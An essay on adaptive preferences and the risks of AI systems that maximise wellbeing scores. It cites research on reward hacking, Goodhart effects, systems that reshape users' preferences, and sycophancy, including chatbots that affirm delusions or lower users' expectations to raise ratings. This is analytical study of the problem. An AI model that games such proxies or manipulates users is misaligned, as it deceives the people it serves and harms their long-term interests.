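In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster took the fable as his model of an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he used the fable to argue against the view that a society should simply give people as much as possible of what they want. On that view, keeping the fox from the grapes would do it no harm because it doesn't want them, even though it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them.

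Elster doesn't condemn every preference that fits a person's circumstances. A Stoic who knows she will never be rich may set out to care less about money, which Elster calls character planning. She chooses the change and knows why, whereas the fox's preferences change without its knowledge, to ease its frustration. Elster thinks people with sour grapes usually belittle what they can't have, while people who plan their characters are more likely to find new value in what they can have.

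He also distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning. A man who has to move from the country to the city may come to prefer the city. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, his preferences are probably just following his situation, but if he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something about it.

Lonely people may have preferences of either kind. Someone who has had few invitations for years may decide that parties are shallow, which spares them some pain. Another may have been to plenty of parties and found that they prefer a quiet evening with a book.

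### Disability and difference

Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that it would be wrong to dismiss this as people persuading themselves not to want what they can't have. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she defends the view that physical disability is a "mere difference", which doesn't by itself make a person worse off. It can still be bad for a particular person, and society's treatment of disabled people often makes it bad. She compares it to being gay, which can make life harder in a hostile town but isn't a defect.

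Barnes accepts that disabled people miss out on some goods. A deaf woman, for example, can't enjoy a string quartet the way a hearing person can. But men can't experience pregnancy, and people don't usually conclude that being male makes someone worse off overall. A disability can also bring goods of its own, such as belonging to a signing community.

She replies that the charge of adaptive preference is circular, because people call a disabled woman's contentment adaptive when they already believe that her disability is bad for her. By the same reasoning, someone who thought it was bad to be gay could dismiss every contented gay person. *Adaptation and illness severity* notes that non-disabled people tend to misjudge life with a disability, imagining it as miserable when disabled people report being nearly as happy as anyone else.

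The panel studies are some evidence against Barnes's view, because people's satisfaction drops when they become disabled and often stays lower for years. But they don't refute it. Losing an ability in middle age means giving up established habits and perhaps a job, which someone born with the disability never has to do. The surveys also put painful illnesses in the same category as deafness, and they can't easily separate the effects of the disability from those of employers and badly designed buildings. Similarly, some of what the colostomy patients would make sacrifices to avoid may be embarrassment, which depends on how other people react.

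Barnes's best-known critics object that if disability is only a difference, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to make a healthy person disabled. Barnes answers that it is wrong to interfere with people without their consent, and that adapting to a new body is difficult even if the new body is no worse. This explains why it is wrong to blind an adult, but it explains much less about a newborn, who has no habits to relearn. If changing a baby's body so profoundly is wrong simply because it is interference, then curing a baby's blindness also seems wrong, which most people would find very hard to accept.

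Cochlear implants make this a practical question. An implant picks up sound and stimulates the hearing nerve electrically. Many children who receive one learn to speak and follow speech, though results vary and the implant doesn't give them ordinary hearing. For children born deaf, implants work best when received in the first few years of life, when children are most able to learn a spoken language. Parents therefore have to decide before the child is old enough to do so.

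If deafness is a harm, the decision about the implant looks fairly easy. Barnes's view makes it harder but is still compatible with choosing the implant, since parents can want to share a language with their child without thinking deafness is a defect. Many members of the signing Deaf community have objected to implants because they don't think deaf children need repair and because their community depends on new members. The community could disappear, like the thirty-member choir, through choices each family made for its own reasons.

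The community's interest is real, but it is a weak reason to limit what one child will be able to do. A better argument for the implant is that it keeps more options open, whether or not deafness is bad. A teenager who dislikes their implant can take off the outer part and live as a deaf person, but one who never had an implant can't go back and learn speech at the age of two. This argument holds only if the parents also teach the child to sign, because a child whose implant works badly may otherwise grow up without a full command of any language.

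Harman discusses parents deciding whether their deaf baby should get a cochlear implant. If they decline, they will love the child they raise, along with the child's friends and language, and will be glad they declined. If they choose the implant, they will be glad of that instead, so their later feelings won't help them decide.

Barnes's argument shouldn't be applied to every harm people get used to. It is about physical disability, and it depends on the testimony of people who value their disabilities and have built good lives around them. There is no comparable body of testimony from people who are glad to be lonely or unemployed.

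### Signs of a distorted judgement

Barnes is right that we can't call a judgement distorted just because we disagree with it. We need evidence of distortion that doesn't depend on already knowing whether the condition is bad.

One possibility is that people have changed how they use the scale. A man who has been very ill may call an ordinary day a 9. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by asking people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other misfortunes, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If the patients had started giving higher ratings in general, they should have rated these higher too, but they didn't. They also ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the other misfortunes, which a change of scale can't explain. The problem does occur elsewhere, though. Older and younger people mean different things by "perfect health", so older people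 report less decline than they otherwise would.

People's judgement of their own condition sometimes conflicts with facts that others can check. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen described a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Widows in Bengal were a badly deprived group, and Sen argued that they had learned to expect and complain of very little. If a doctor examined both groups and found the widows at least as ill, that would show that the widows' answers were mistaken, without relying on a theory of the good life.

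How a person adapted also matters. *Adaptation and illness severity* gives a list of forms of adaptation, taken from the philosopher Paul Menzel and his colleagues, that begins with denial. People who deny what they have lost will get simple questions about it wrong. A blind woman who has learned to read braille and cross a city alone has also adapted, but she can state exactly what she can't do, and she takes it into account when she says that her life is going well.

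The best sign of sour grapes would be a preference that changes when the options do. Suppose some patients want an operation until their insurer refuses to pay for it. If they say the next week that they never really wanted it, though they have learned nothing new about it, they are probably protecting themselves from disappointment. The evidence is stronger if they want it again as soon as the insurer agrees to pay. A preference that stays the same when a better option becomes available is much more likely to be the person's own. The colostomy patients still want normal bowels, which makes it hard to call their preferences adaptive in Elster's sense.

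Healthy people's judgements should have to pass similar tests. The adaptation exercise raised their ratings of life with paraplegia, which showed that their first ratings were low partly because they had failed to imagine what that life would be like. They may also prefer their own condition because it is familiar, the kind of bias the reversal test is designed to detect.

Evidence that a preference is distorted is a reason to check it, but doesn't show what the person would want without the distortion. Suppose the lonely person says they no longer care for company. Their sister could invite them to small dinners that are easy to get to and leave. If they go to three or four, have a pleasant time and still prefer to stay at home, she should probably believe them. If they insist they have always hated dinners, but their old messages show that they planned one every month, she has a good reason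 to ask what changed.

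## What happens when an AI system maximises a wellbeing score

An AI system trained to raise a wellbeing score has mainly that score to go on, whereas the sister has old messages, a few dinners and years of knowing the person. Its designers might use a mood rating at the end of each conversation, or a yearly question about life satisfaction, because these are easy to collect. Such a rating is a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for what people want. A proxy that leaves something out can still be a decent guide to how people are doing, but problems start when a system maximises it.

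### How a system uses up what the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a mathematical model to show how this happens. In the model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers can't list everything the person cares about, so the score covers only some of the attributes. The system changes the world bit by bit to raise the score.

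Suppose the system has settled on an outcome where some unscored attribute is above its lowest possible level. It could lower that attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a scored one, and get a higher score, so it hadn't reached the highest score. If the system settles anywhere, then, every unscored attribute must be as low as it can go. This can happen without any hostility to those attributes, because lowering them does not reduce the score.

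Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with happiness and beauty that works just as well for a student's comfort and skill. Let comfort be *x* and skill be *y*, neither of which can fall below 0, and suppose the student's life goes better the larger *x* + *y* is. The limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of comfort or skill uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best possible outcome is 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Suppose the student starts with 3 of each and gets an assistant whose score counts only comfort. The table shows one path the assistant could take.

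| Comfort (the score) | Skill (unscored) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the assistant makes the student's life better. There are spare resources, so it can raise comfort without affecting skill, perhaps by rewording a confusing question. After that, comfort rises only if skill falls. The last step raises comfort by 0.05 and lowers skill by 0.70. The score rises in every row, so a designer who looked only at the score would see steady progress.

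Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a website that ranks posts. They suppose its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but score only revenue and engagement because the others are harder to measure. The total value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. It eventually drops whichever two of the four the designers score.

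Something similar happens in real training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a higher proxy reward goes with better answers early in a language model's training, but superficial features later dominate the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### When maximising the score does harm

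How bad things get depends on how far the unscored goods can fall. A student can't have less than no skill, so the total in the example never drops below 4.25. But some goods can fall below zero, as when trust between neighbours turns into a feud. If the unscored good in the example could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can fall below any level if some unscored attribute can fall far enough, and if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. The second condition typically holds when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before.

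Neth has two objections to this result. First, it doesn't show that maximising a score leaves people worse off. A student who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, would end at 4.25, slightly better off despite having no skill. Second, the result excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a badly chosen score can do harm in those cases too.

Neth's replacement condition, which he calls Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It holds when people now have at least some of a good that isn't scored, and every possible outcome with that good at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the score will then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The student who starts at 3 and 3 meets the condition, but the one who starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. Someone with a few friends meets it if a life with no friends and very pleasant chatbot conversations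 would be worse than the life they have, and most people would say it would be. Someone with no friends doesn't meet it because they have none to lose, although they might still miss out on friends they could have made.

These results apply to the long run and don't show how quickly a system gets there. A student who uses an assistant for a month may never reach the rows where the total falls.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion that probably fits current assistants better. They assume that a system has limited effort to spend, and that its behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on what its designers wanted. They prove that it still puts too little effort into whatever the score leaves out. Suppose comfort and skill matter equally, the score covers only comfort, and the score and the designers' aims influence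 the system equally. The system then gives skill half as much weight as comfort. If quality rises with the square root of effort, it puts 80% of its effort into comfort and 20% into skill, when an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang expect the gap to grow as assistants get more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. An assistant with 10 tools has 45 pairs to check, and one with 20 tools has 190. Unless spending on tests grows that fast, the tests will cover a shrinking share of the pairs. Many pairs may be harmless, though, so covering a smaller share doesn't have to mean more harm.

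All these arguments apply only if giving up the unscored good raises the system's score. If skill made the student more comfortable later, a score covering many years would give the system a reason to protect that skill. But such a score may not solve the problem when the unscored good doesn't add to later comfort.

### What adaptation hides

A score covering many years helps only if losses keep showing up in it, and people get used to some losses completely. For example, a man who loves to cook and is good at it might rate his life 7 out of 10. If a kitchen robot takes over, his rating might fall to 6 in the first year and 6.5 in the second, then stay at 7.2 from the third year on, because he no longer misses cooking and his evenings are easier. The robot looks like a mistake after one year. Over ten years he has lost 1.5 points and gained 1.6, so it looks like a small success, even though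 he may have forgotten how to make a sauce by then. Over longer periods, it looks better still.

A hedonist would call this a success. But as the colostomy patients showed, people can give a good rating and still care about what they lost. To find out, the designers would have to ask the man what he would give to be able to cook again, or ask him to make dinner. A score would probably reflect unemployment or a serious disability, but it could more easily miss lost skills.

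Relief that fades causes the opposite problem, because a system can earn credit for it repeatedly. Suppose one AI companion lifts its user's mood from 4 to 6 every evening, but the mood is back at 4 by morning. Another spends ten awkward evenings persuading its user to rejoin a choir. The user's mood stays at 4 during those conversations, and then the user rejoins the choir and stops opening the app. If the company records mood only at the end of each conversation, the first companion gets a 6 every night, while the second gets ten 4s and then no more scores. Training on these records would favour the first companion.

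Needing relief every day is bad when something else could end the need and the relief makes that less likely. It isn't bad in itself, since many people need glasses every day without being harmed by them. The relief may also get weaker. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites evidence that people enjoy a favourite food less when they eat it repeatedly, and that people who have become less sensitive to a pleasure such as a drug may turn to addictive behaviour to compensate. An AI companion whose conversations had begun to bore its user could keep the ratings up by making them longer or more intense.

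A system can also raise ratings by lowering expectations. *Subjective functions* describes a gambling experiment in which people's moment-to-moment wellbeing depended strongly on prediction errors, the differences between what they had recently won and what they had expected to win. Suppose a lonely person's rating of an evening is how good it was minus how good they expected it to be. They expect a 7 and get a 6, so the rating is −1. An AI companion could help them make friends until their evenings are worth 8, which would raise the rating to +1 but might take a year. Or it could remark that most friendships fade anyway. If they then expected only a 5, an evening worth 6 would also rate +1.

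The remark takes one sentence, so a system that maximised this rating would have good reason to start with it. The system might have to keep making such remarks, because after a few evenings worth 6 the person would expect a 6 again.

Expecting less is sometimes wise. Someone with an incurable illness may ask for help giving up hopes that only cause pain. But the lonely person didn't ask for such help, and is closer to Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, except that here an AI system suggests the idea.

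### Systems that change the people who judge them

An AI system can change many things about a person besides their expectations, including their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system affects the preferences that people will later use to judge it. In the paper's main example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the company trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

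In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them all the time if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first one the system shows him −100. Seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two rounds and positive from the third. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases where a change in preferences is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the changed person would give higher ratings on average.

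Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should maximise, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
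| The person's at each moment | The system changes people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation is even easier to justify |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| The one they would have had without the AI | The system gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still influence them |
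| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be very little the system can do |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Quick manipulation such as clickbait still pays |
| One judgement that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every judgement the person might come to have | The system may act only if all of them prefer this to its doing nothing, which can rule out everything |

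Judging wellbeing by a person's starting preferences can also harm them. If Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life, a system that maximised his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The second row is a particular problem for wellbeing scores because many of them are based on how people feel when they look back. In Harman's cochlear implant case, parents may be glad of their decision whichever way they decide. An AI system scored on their later gladness could therefore get the same score for advising either choice.

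Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a perfect rule, but they take some comfort in how people help friends whose preferences keep changing, usually acceptably and without a theory. Neth cites later work by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) on manipulation and deception in models trained on user feedback. Neth thinks that models become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it.

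### Training on approval

Most chatbots learn partly from raters, who compare possible replies and choose the one they prefer. Training then makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this works well for code or summaries, where a person can tell at once whether the reply is good, but they think it works badly when people ask for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions.

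One example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may even be true, and a rater who saw only that exchange would probably approve. But repeated for weeks, the reply can keep the person from admitting that nothing is going to happen, and ratings of single replies won't reflect that harm.

Maximising a wellbeing score often leads to sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. A good friend can comfort someone without agreeing that their boss is plotting against them. Approval ratings tend to confuse comfort with agreement, because agreement feels supportive. Companies add to the pressure when they charge by use or track how many users come back, since the best outcome for a user may be to close the app. In the worst cases that Anderson and colleagues cite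 from press reports, chatbots affirmed users' delusions for days, even when the users asked for a sanity check.

Training on how people's lives turn out, the obvious remedy, runs into the credit-assignment problem. Suppose an assistant sends someone 400 messages over three months, and the person then says they regret leaving their job. The assistant may have contributed to the decision in message 12 or message 300, or the new employer may just be awful. One late answer has to serve as feedback on all 400 messages, so training tends to rely on signals that arrive after every message, such as approval.

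Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get a better signal. The least demanding is to rate single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to see another person's side. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict anything that matters. A more demanding way is to train a second model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. If a soothing reply lowers the predicted chance of a good outcome from 40% to 35% and a hard question then raises it to 60%, the reply loses 5 points and the question gains 25. The most demanding way is to wait, then compare whole conversations that ended in clarity with ones that ended in regret.

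The prediction model spreads credit over the replies, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good outcome. The predictions are also only a proxy for good outcomes, so a system trained hard enough on them could learn to produce conversations that merely resemble the ones that end well.

Anderson and colleagues' main proposal is that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing, and that users can switch on. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. For the student with a problem due in the morning, the concierge would write out the solution, the collaborator might work through it line by line with the student, and the coach might ask to see an attempt first. Anderson and colleagues point out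 that today's assistants are mostly concierges, even for people who would prefer a collaborator or a coach.

In this mode, the assistant would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, say what it had noticed, and ask whether the user wanted it to take a different role. In more serious cases, it could go on to suggest outside help.

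One objection is that this is paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, can leave it and can overrule the assistant, which must briefly explain why it disagrees and tie its reasons to the user's goals or to evidence. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels also steer people, and they want someone to audit those too. This is a good answer for most adults, although they can leave the mode just when they most need it.

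Another objection is that measuring people's lives for months would be unreliable and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that such measurement is hard. They propose short, voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later that collect as little data as possible. They would use these first to test the mode, and later to train it only if the follow-ups prove valid. They also point out that companies already train on engagement, which affects people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. That is a fair reply to defenders of the present system, but it doesn't show that the follow-ups would work.

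They accept that ordinary training can stay the default for those who think it should. They object to changing the product instead of the training, because new buttons and labels would always have to counteract the model's learned tendency to please.

Their case against approval is convincing, but the measures they propose instead can fail in some of the same ways. These include lower regret, progress towards goals, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a standard questionnaire. They distrust momentary pleasure partly because people get used to it, but people also get used to losses, so a satisfaction rating a year later could fail to reflect what the man who can no longer cook has lost. An assistant could reduce regret by helping people decide well, or by convincing them afterwards that they had. Progress towards a goal is harder to fake if somebody checks it, for example by testing whether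 the student can solve a new problem alone.

### Adding more goods to the score

A natural response to a score that leaves things out is to add them. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) proposes a reward that weighs short-term pleasure against long-term fulfilment. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and propose a score that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would add this score to what a system already maximises, such as profit or engagement, and give it more weight as AI makes society richer. They don't think it is ready for an AI system to maximise on its own. Spiritual wellbeing includes meaning and purpose, but none of the six headings is skill or achievement, so the score could still miss the student's algebra, though Ruan and colleagues say that others can extend the list.

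A wellbeing score can include every good people value and still lead to a bad outcome if it weighs those goods wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to scores of this kind. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant is scored on both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. With the wrong weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that if an outcome leaves no way to increase one good without reducing another, some score that rewards every good would lead a system to that outcome, even if people would hate it.

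This shows that such scores exist, but Cross and colleagues are careful not to say they are likely. The comfort and skill example gives some idea of how much the weights matter. The table shows the outcome if the assistant's score includes skill but gives comfort more weight.

| Weight on comfort, if skill counts as 1 | Comfort | Skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
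| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| skill left out | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

If the score weights comfort twice as heavily as it should, the student loses very little. At four times the right weight, the student is no better off than before getting the assistant, and at ten times, the student is clearly worse off. So adding a good to the score helps even when its weight is wrong, provided the weight isn't too far off.

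Another way to combine goods is to multiply them. Ruan and colleagues describe a benchmark that rates AI models' answers on seven dimensions and uses a geometric mean, so that a strong result on one can't hide a weak result on another. If someone has 9 of one good and 1 of another, the ordinary average is 5, the same as for someone with 5 of each, but the geometric mean is 3 (the square root of 9 × 1). A system that maximised the geometric mean would have a strong reason not to let any scored good get close to zero.

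Measuring the new goods is harder than listing them. Research on effort justification suggests that people can rate a task as more meaningful because it was needlessly hard. If a system measures autonomy by the number of choices people make, it can raise the score by asking them to confirm everything. If it measures achievement by the number of goals they reach, it can suggest easier goals. Rewarding a step towards a good can also keep people from reaching the good itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes a system stay at that step permanently. An AI companion that earned points whenever its user rehearsed a conversation with a friend might keep arranging rehearsals instead of encouraging the user to talk to the friend.

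A wellbeing score is harder to exploit when it uses several measures of the same good, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining them could make the score more robust. Neth agrees that this can help, but points out that a set of measures can still miss something nobody knows how to measure.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends keeping some measures out of the score and using them only as a check. A school could let an assistant learn from students' ratings and then test the students every term with the assistant switched off. If the ratings rose and the test results fell, the school would know something had gone wrong. If the company then added the test results to the score, the school would need a new check.

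Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. People could stop the system at intervals and change what it maximises, or forbid it to change anything the score leaves out. Neth objects that both remedies seem to require measuring what people used a proxy to avoid measuring. He prefers to stop the system whenever life as a whole seems to be getting worse, though people who had adapted to a loss might not notice the decline.

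Forbidding changes works surprisingly well in the example. An assistant that maximised comfort but could never let skill fall below 3 would stop at a comfort of 3.58 and a skill of 3. The total of 6.58 is almost as good as the best possible. The designers would have to measure the student's skill, but they wouldn't have to decide how much comfort it was worth. But the rule protects only what somebody thought to measure. If the assistant also made the student less likely to ask classmates for help, neither the score nor the rule would prevent this.

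## What experiments show when AI takes over effort or eases loneliness

The idea that an assistant could lower a student's skill or keep the student from asking classmates for help has so far been an assumption. Researchers have begun to test such worries, and *Against frictionless AI* sets out several of these worries. Zohar and colleagues accept that AI can usefully remove excessive difficulty, but fear it will also remove the moderate difficulty that does people good. They also describe a possible vicious circle in which people's own work looks poor next to a machine's, so they put in less effort, get less out of the work and rely on the machine even more.

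They count any relief from loneliness as real progress, because loneliness raises the risk of dementia, stroke and early death. But they worry that an AI companion will also dull the feeling that prompts people to seek company. Unlike a good friend, it would also rarely tell its user when they are wrong.

How much someone loses by relying on AI depends on their age and circumstances. Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, or to someone whose disability keeps them at home. A teenager who is still learning to make friends has more to lose. Similarly, a chatbot can save time for a professor who learned to write decades ago, but it may keep a student from ever learning.

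Washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove effort, and hardly anyone regrets them. Zohar and colleagues argue that AI differs from these tools because it takes over intellectual and creative work rather than physical or clerical work, and because it can remove nearly all the effort, including the effort that was doing people good.

The first difference doesn't help them much, because some intellectual work, such as formatting a bibliography, is as dull as laundry, and some physical work, such as building a dry stone wall, can be absorbing. The second difference matters, and it applies when a student pastes in a finished proof, but not when the same student uses the chatbot to format a bibliography. The reply therefore justifies objecting to some uses of AI, if there is evidence that people lose something when they skip the effort.

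### Losing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The second experiment repeated this with an improved design, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

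The table gives the results for the final three problems, after exclusions.

| | People | Solved: had AI before | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all. But people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, so the group that worked alone lost more of its weakest members.

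In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues had everyone start with three easy problems alone, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case losing a sidebar was itself distracting. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. A 6-point gap is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

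Skipping did rise significantly in the reading experiment, which counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip because nobody could have read the passage that fast. Across the experiments, the evidence that people solved fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to, much as people get used to a pay rise. They also think people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the other group had just had more practice. An experiment could test this by having some people read the worked solutions for the same length of time, with no chatbot. If they did as badly as the people who had the assistant, lost practice would be enough to explain the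 result.

How well people did on the final problems seems to depend a good deal on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those given the assistant said they mostly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Those who asked for answers also skipped problems more than twice as often as those who asked for hints.

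But people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, and one result suggests that this choice reflects what they were already like. The 37 people who ignored the assistant worked alone, just like the group without AI, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than that group. People who turn down a shortcut are probably keener or more confident than average, and people who ask for hints may be too. The groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the start, but three easy problems measure ability only roughly, and determination even less well.

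### Tutors that hold back the answer

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested whether hints protect learning by controlling which high school mathematics students received them. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the trial, students who practised with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A scaffolded tutor, which supports students through a problem instead of simply solving it, reduced this harm but didn't fully remove it.

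This result is encouraging for people who want to separate the good from the harm. The link between effort and learning is causal, so a better tool should be able to help students with less loss of learning, and this one did. But a tutor that does a little less harm than a plain chatbot may still leave students worse off than practising without AI. Whether it would then be worth using depends on what else they gain. If they learned nearly as much in half the time and with less frustration, many would accept the small loss in learning.

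The loss may also last. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the assistant, so their experiments can't show whether the effect lasted longer. They cite a trial by Barcaui, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting drops in performance.

We don't yet know whether young people lose more, as Zohar and colleagues expect. The adults in Liu's experiments had been taught fractions at school, so most had a skill to fall back on. A ten-year-old who uses the assistant from the first lesson might never learn that skill. This is plausible, but to test it well, researchers would need to give the same assistant to beginners of different ages and to people who already have the skill.

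### Taking advice

An assistant can also take over the work of deciding what to do about a job or a marriage. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given the control group suggestions about hobbies, and about 60% of that group said they had followed them.

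The advice had no measurable benefit for people's wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, as might be expected after 20 minutes on a problem. By the follow-up, the groups were about equal. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, and people who act on suggestions may already be readier to change.

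Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. It also covered only one conversation per person. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

If the reports are roughly accurate, more than 60% of people followed the chatbot's advice even when the action was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have large consequences. They may not have followed it blindly, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

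Mill thought that people's judgement grows only with use. A test of this would resemble Liu's final three problems. People who had spent a few months asking a chatbot what to do would face a new dilemma without it, and researchers would compare how well they and others handled it. Luettgau and colleagues measured mood and wellbeing, so their results don't show whether Mill was right.

### Agreement and apology

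Advice can do harm by being too agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

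Cheng and colleagues tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those whose model endorsed their actions felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the model's replies more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trained a model on their ratings would make it more agreeable.

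The experiment had no neutral model, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Some of the 800 may also have been in the right, with nothing to apologise for. That is less of a problem in the other two experiments, which found larger effects and asked people to imagine themselves in quarrels that the forum had already judged against them.

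These findings support Zohar and colleagues' point about friends who disagree. They also suggest that a designer could keep some of what people like about a kind chatbot. One experiment varied tone separately from agreement, and a warm, human-sounding style did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could probably be gentle with someone who had shouted at their sister and still ask how the sister might have felt.

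### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a chatbot can cheer people up for a while. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing about the same topics in a journal.

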